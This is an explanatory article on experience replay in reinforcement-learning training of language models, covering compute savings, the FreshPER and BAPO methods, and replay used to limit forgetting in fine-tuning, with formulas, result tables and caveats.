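Writing answers can take more than 80% of the computing in a training run. In *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) asked how often a model should reuse its answers. Reuse reduces the computing needed for each update, but old answers come from an earlier version of the model, and repeating them makes the training data less varied.

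*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a walk-through of that paper, sets out the costs. Some processors, W of them, write answers while another T train on them. Suppose writing a batch takes μ times as much computing as training on it. Without replay, the processors all stay busy only if W/T equals μ, and if C is the cost of training on one batch, an update costs

C · (1 + μ)

With a buffer, the trainers can keep working without waiting for new answers, and an update costs

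C · (1 + W/T)

Suppose a system has eight processors, and generating a batch of answers takes three times as much compute as training on it (μ = 3). Without replay, six processors generate answers and two train the model, so each update takes 4C of compute, where C is the compute used for training alone. If replay lets five generate and three train, each update takes 2.67C, a third less, and the model trains on each answer an average of 1.8 times instead of once.

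The theory in the paper combines the three effects in one expression, which the best settings make as small as possible:

σ²(x) · (1 + y/μ) · (1/y + 1/x + ρ)

Here y is the number of answers drawn for each new one, and x measures how far back the buffer reaches. The first factor is the noise that old answers add, which grows with x. The second is the cost of training more on each answer. The third is the loss of variety, where ρ reflects how closely related the stored answers are. For a given x, the best amount of reuse is

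y = √(μ / (ρ + 1/x))

If writing answers becomes four times as expensive, the model should therefore reuse them twice as much, other things being equal.

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B on a set of math problems, a well-chosen buffer matched the accuracy of training without replay while using up to about 40% less compute. Each update could be slightly less effective, but the reduction in compute more than made up for this. Larger buffers made learning slower but more stable, and could delay or prevent the collapse that often follows a model's best score. Replay also improved pass@k for larger k more than pass@1, much as it did for Shen and colleagues.

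*ExGRPO* (2025) reports a similar effect on stability. Llama-3.1 8B collapsed during on-policy training but reached higher rewards with replay. The method worked best when half of the data was old.

Replay's theoretical savings in computing may not shorten a real run by the same amount. *ReFlow* (2026) points out that replay changes the balance of work between generating samples and training on them, and doesn't guarantee faster training overall.

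### Letting old answers fade

Sampling the most useful-looking answers more often can backfire if the buffer ignores their age. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called FreshPER. It gives each stored attempt the priority

(|r| + ε) · exp(−Δ/τ)

where r is its reward, ε is a small constant, Δ is its age in training steps, and τ sets how quickly old attempts fade. With τ at 500, the priority halves about every 347 steps. FreshPER draws attempts in proportion to their priority raised to the power 0.6, so a 500-step-old attempt is 55% as likely to come up as a new one with the same reward.

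The reason for an exponential is that importance weights become more uneven as the current model moves away from the one that wrote the answers. The number of answers that effectively contribute, out of n, is at most

n · exp(−D)

where D is the KL divergence between the two models. Ma and colleagues then assume that D grows steadily with the number of steps. They present this as a rough approximation, and it's why τ needs tuning for each task.

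The table gives each method's best score during training. "Plain priority" is the same method without the age factor.

| Task | On-policy | Plain priority | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
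| FrozenLake, crossing a grid with holes, as text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, as images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Plain priority was worse than no replay on all seven tasks. Atari agents with prioritized replay update an item's priority whenever they train on it. Plain priority instead uses the size of the reward, which never changes, so an old success stays near the top however well the model has learned it. The result shows that fixed priorities need some way to fade, but it's weaker evidence against prioritizing in general.

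FreshPER's lead was large on three tasks and very small on two. In the main comparison, it scored 0.305 on the text version of FrozenLake, a lead of 0.008. That lead means little, because its score on the task ranged from 0.266 to 0.336 in a separate test of different values of τ. The method can be sensitive to τ. In the same test, it scored 2.30 on simple Sokoban with τ = 500 but −0.90 with τ = 1,500, no better than without the age factor.

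The main comparison also lacks a run that samples recent attempts without regard to reward, so it can't show whether the gains come from favoring large rewards or only from reusing recent data. FreshPER also made two extra updates on stored attempts in each round of training, which may have helped.

Replay had no clear benefit on two easier tasks. In a simple navigation game, all the methods found the best route, though replay made learning temporarily less stable. On grade-school math problems, the model scored more than 93% before training, so it had little room to improve.

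### Trying hard problems again

A buffer can store the problem and have the current model write new answers to it. This resembles Go-Exploit, which starts new games from old positions. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, use the idea for problems that the model has failed, in a method called BAPO. Its training batches draw on three sources:

- **New groups** that contain both right and wrong answers.
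- **Hard problems that the model failed earlier.** At regular intervals, such as every five steps, the current model tries them again. A problem enters the batch if the model now does better but still makes mistakes.
- **Recent answers to moderately difficult problems.** These fill any remaining space and come from the last three steps only, to limit staleness.

Wan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. They compared BAPO with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps generating answers until it has enough mixed groups. RePO adds ordinary replay to GRPO.

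| Method | Average accuracy | Answer groups generated or re-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.9% | – |
| GRPO | 51.6% | 677,000 |
| RePO | 50.5% | 677,000 |
| DAPO | 54.2% | 1,921,000 |
| BAPO | 56.0% | 733,000 |

The last column shows the number of individual answers in those groups. BAPO was more accurate than DAPO with well under half as many answers. Ordinary replay did slightly worse than no replay.

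Removing parts of BAPO shows that the repeat attempts matter most. On a number puzzle called Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3% with the full method, 51.6% without the recent answers, and 47.8% without the repeat attempts. GRPO, which reuses nothing, averaged 49.4%, slightly better than reusing recent answers without retrying hard problems. On geometry problems, removing either part left the model below GRPO.

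On Countdown, BAPO's lead over DAPO fell from 2.0 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to almost nothing with a 7-billion-parameter model. On geometry, its lead rose from 0.6 points with 3 billion parameters to 1.4 with 7 billion.

Wan and colleagues also tracked training problems on which the model had failed all eight of its first attempts. After three passes through the data, the model had improved on 31% of them with BAPO and 19% with GRPO. Because the model trained on these problems, the difference may overstate BAPO's advantage on new hard problems.

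### Keeping abilities from before training

A buffer of math answers can preserve a model's skill at mathematics, but it has no examples to help the model retain its Welsh or its ability to follow instructions. Whether the model keeps those abilities depends partly on how it is trained. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models forget less of what they could do before when trained with online reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy answers from a dataset.

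One likely reason is that on-policy training can reinforce only answers the model already sometimes writes. Supervised fine-tuning can push it toward answers it would almost never have written, which may require larger changes. On-policy training can therefore harm general abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does and still cause forgetting within a run, as it did in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

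When a model does need supervised fine-tuning, replay can mix in examples of its earlier behavior. Jupiter-N is a version of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Super with added training in Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes three kinds of replay data:

- 8,200 conversations in which the original model answered existing prompts
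- about 2,060 examples of the original model's step-by-step reasoning
- 15,000 examples from the data that Nvidia had used to train it

Together they made up 22% of the training examples. The conversations are a form of pseudo-rehearsal that uses realistic prompts instead of random inputs. The training used LoRA, a technique that changes only a small set of added weights, which may also have limited forgetting.

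Jupiter-N improved on the new skills and kept the old ones that Drayson tested. Its score rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on a set of terminal tasks and from 54% to 72% on a Welsh science test, though the Welsh test has only 50 questions. On grade-school mathematics it scored 94.0%, compared with 93.6% before. With reasoning turned on, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, stayed at 90.2%.

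Drayson doesn't report a version of the large model trained without replay, so these scores can't show how much replay contributed. Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter model offer a rough comparison:

| Small model | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| Trained without self-generated replay | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| Trained with self-generated replay | 88.2% | 81.1% |

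Replay appears to have restored most of the model's lost ability to follow instructions but none of its lost mathematical ability. Drayson also changed other settings between the runs, so replay may not account for all of the gain in following instructions. The self-generated conversations came from chat and instruction-following prompts, which could explain why they didn't improve mathematical ability.
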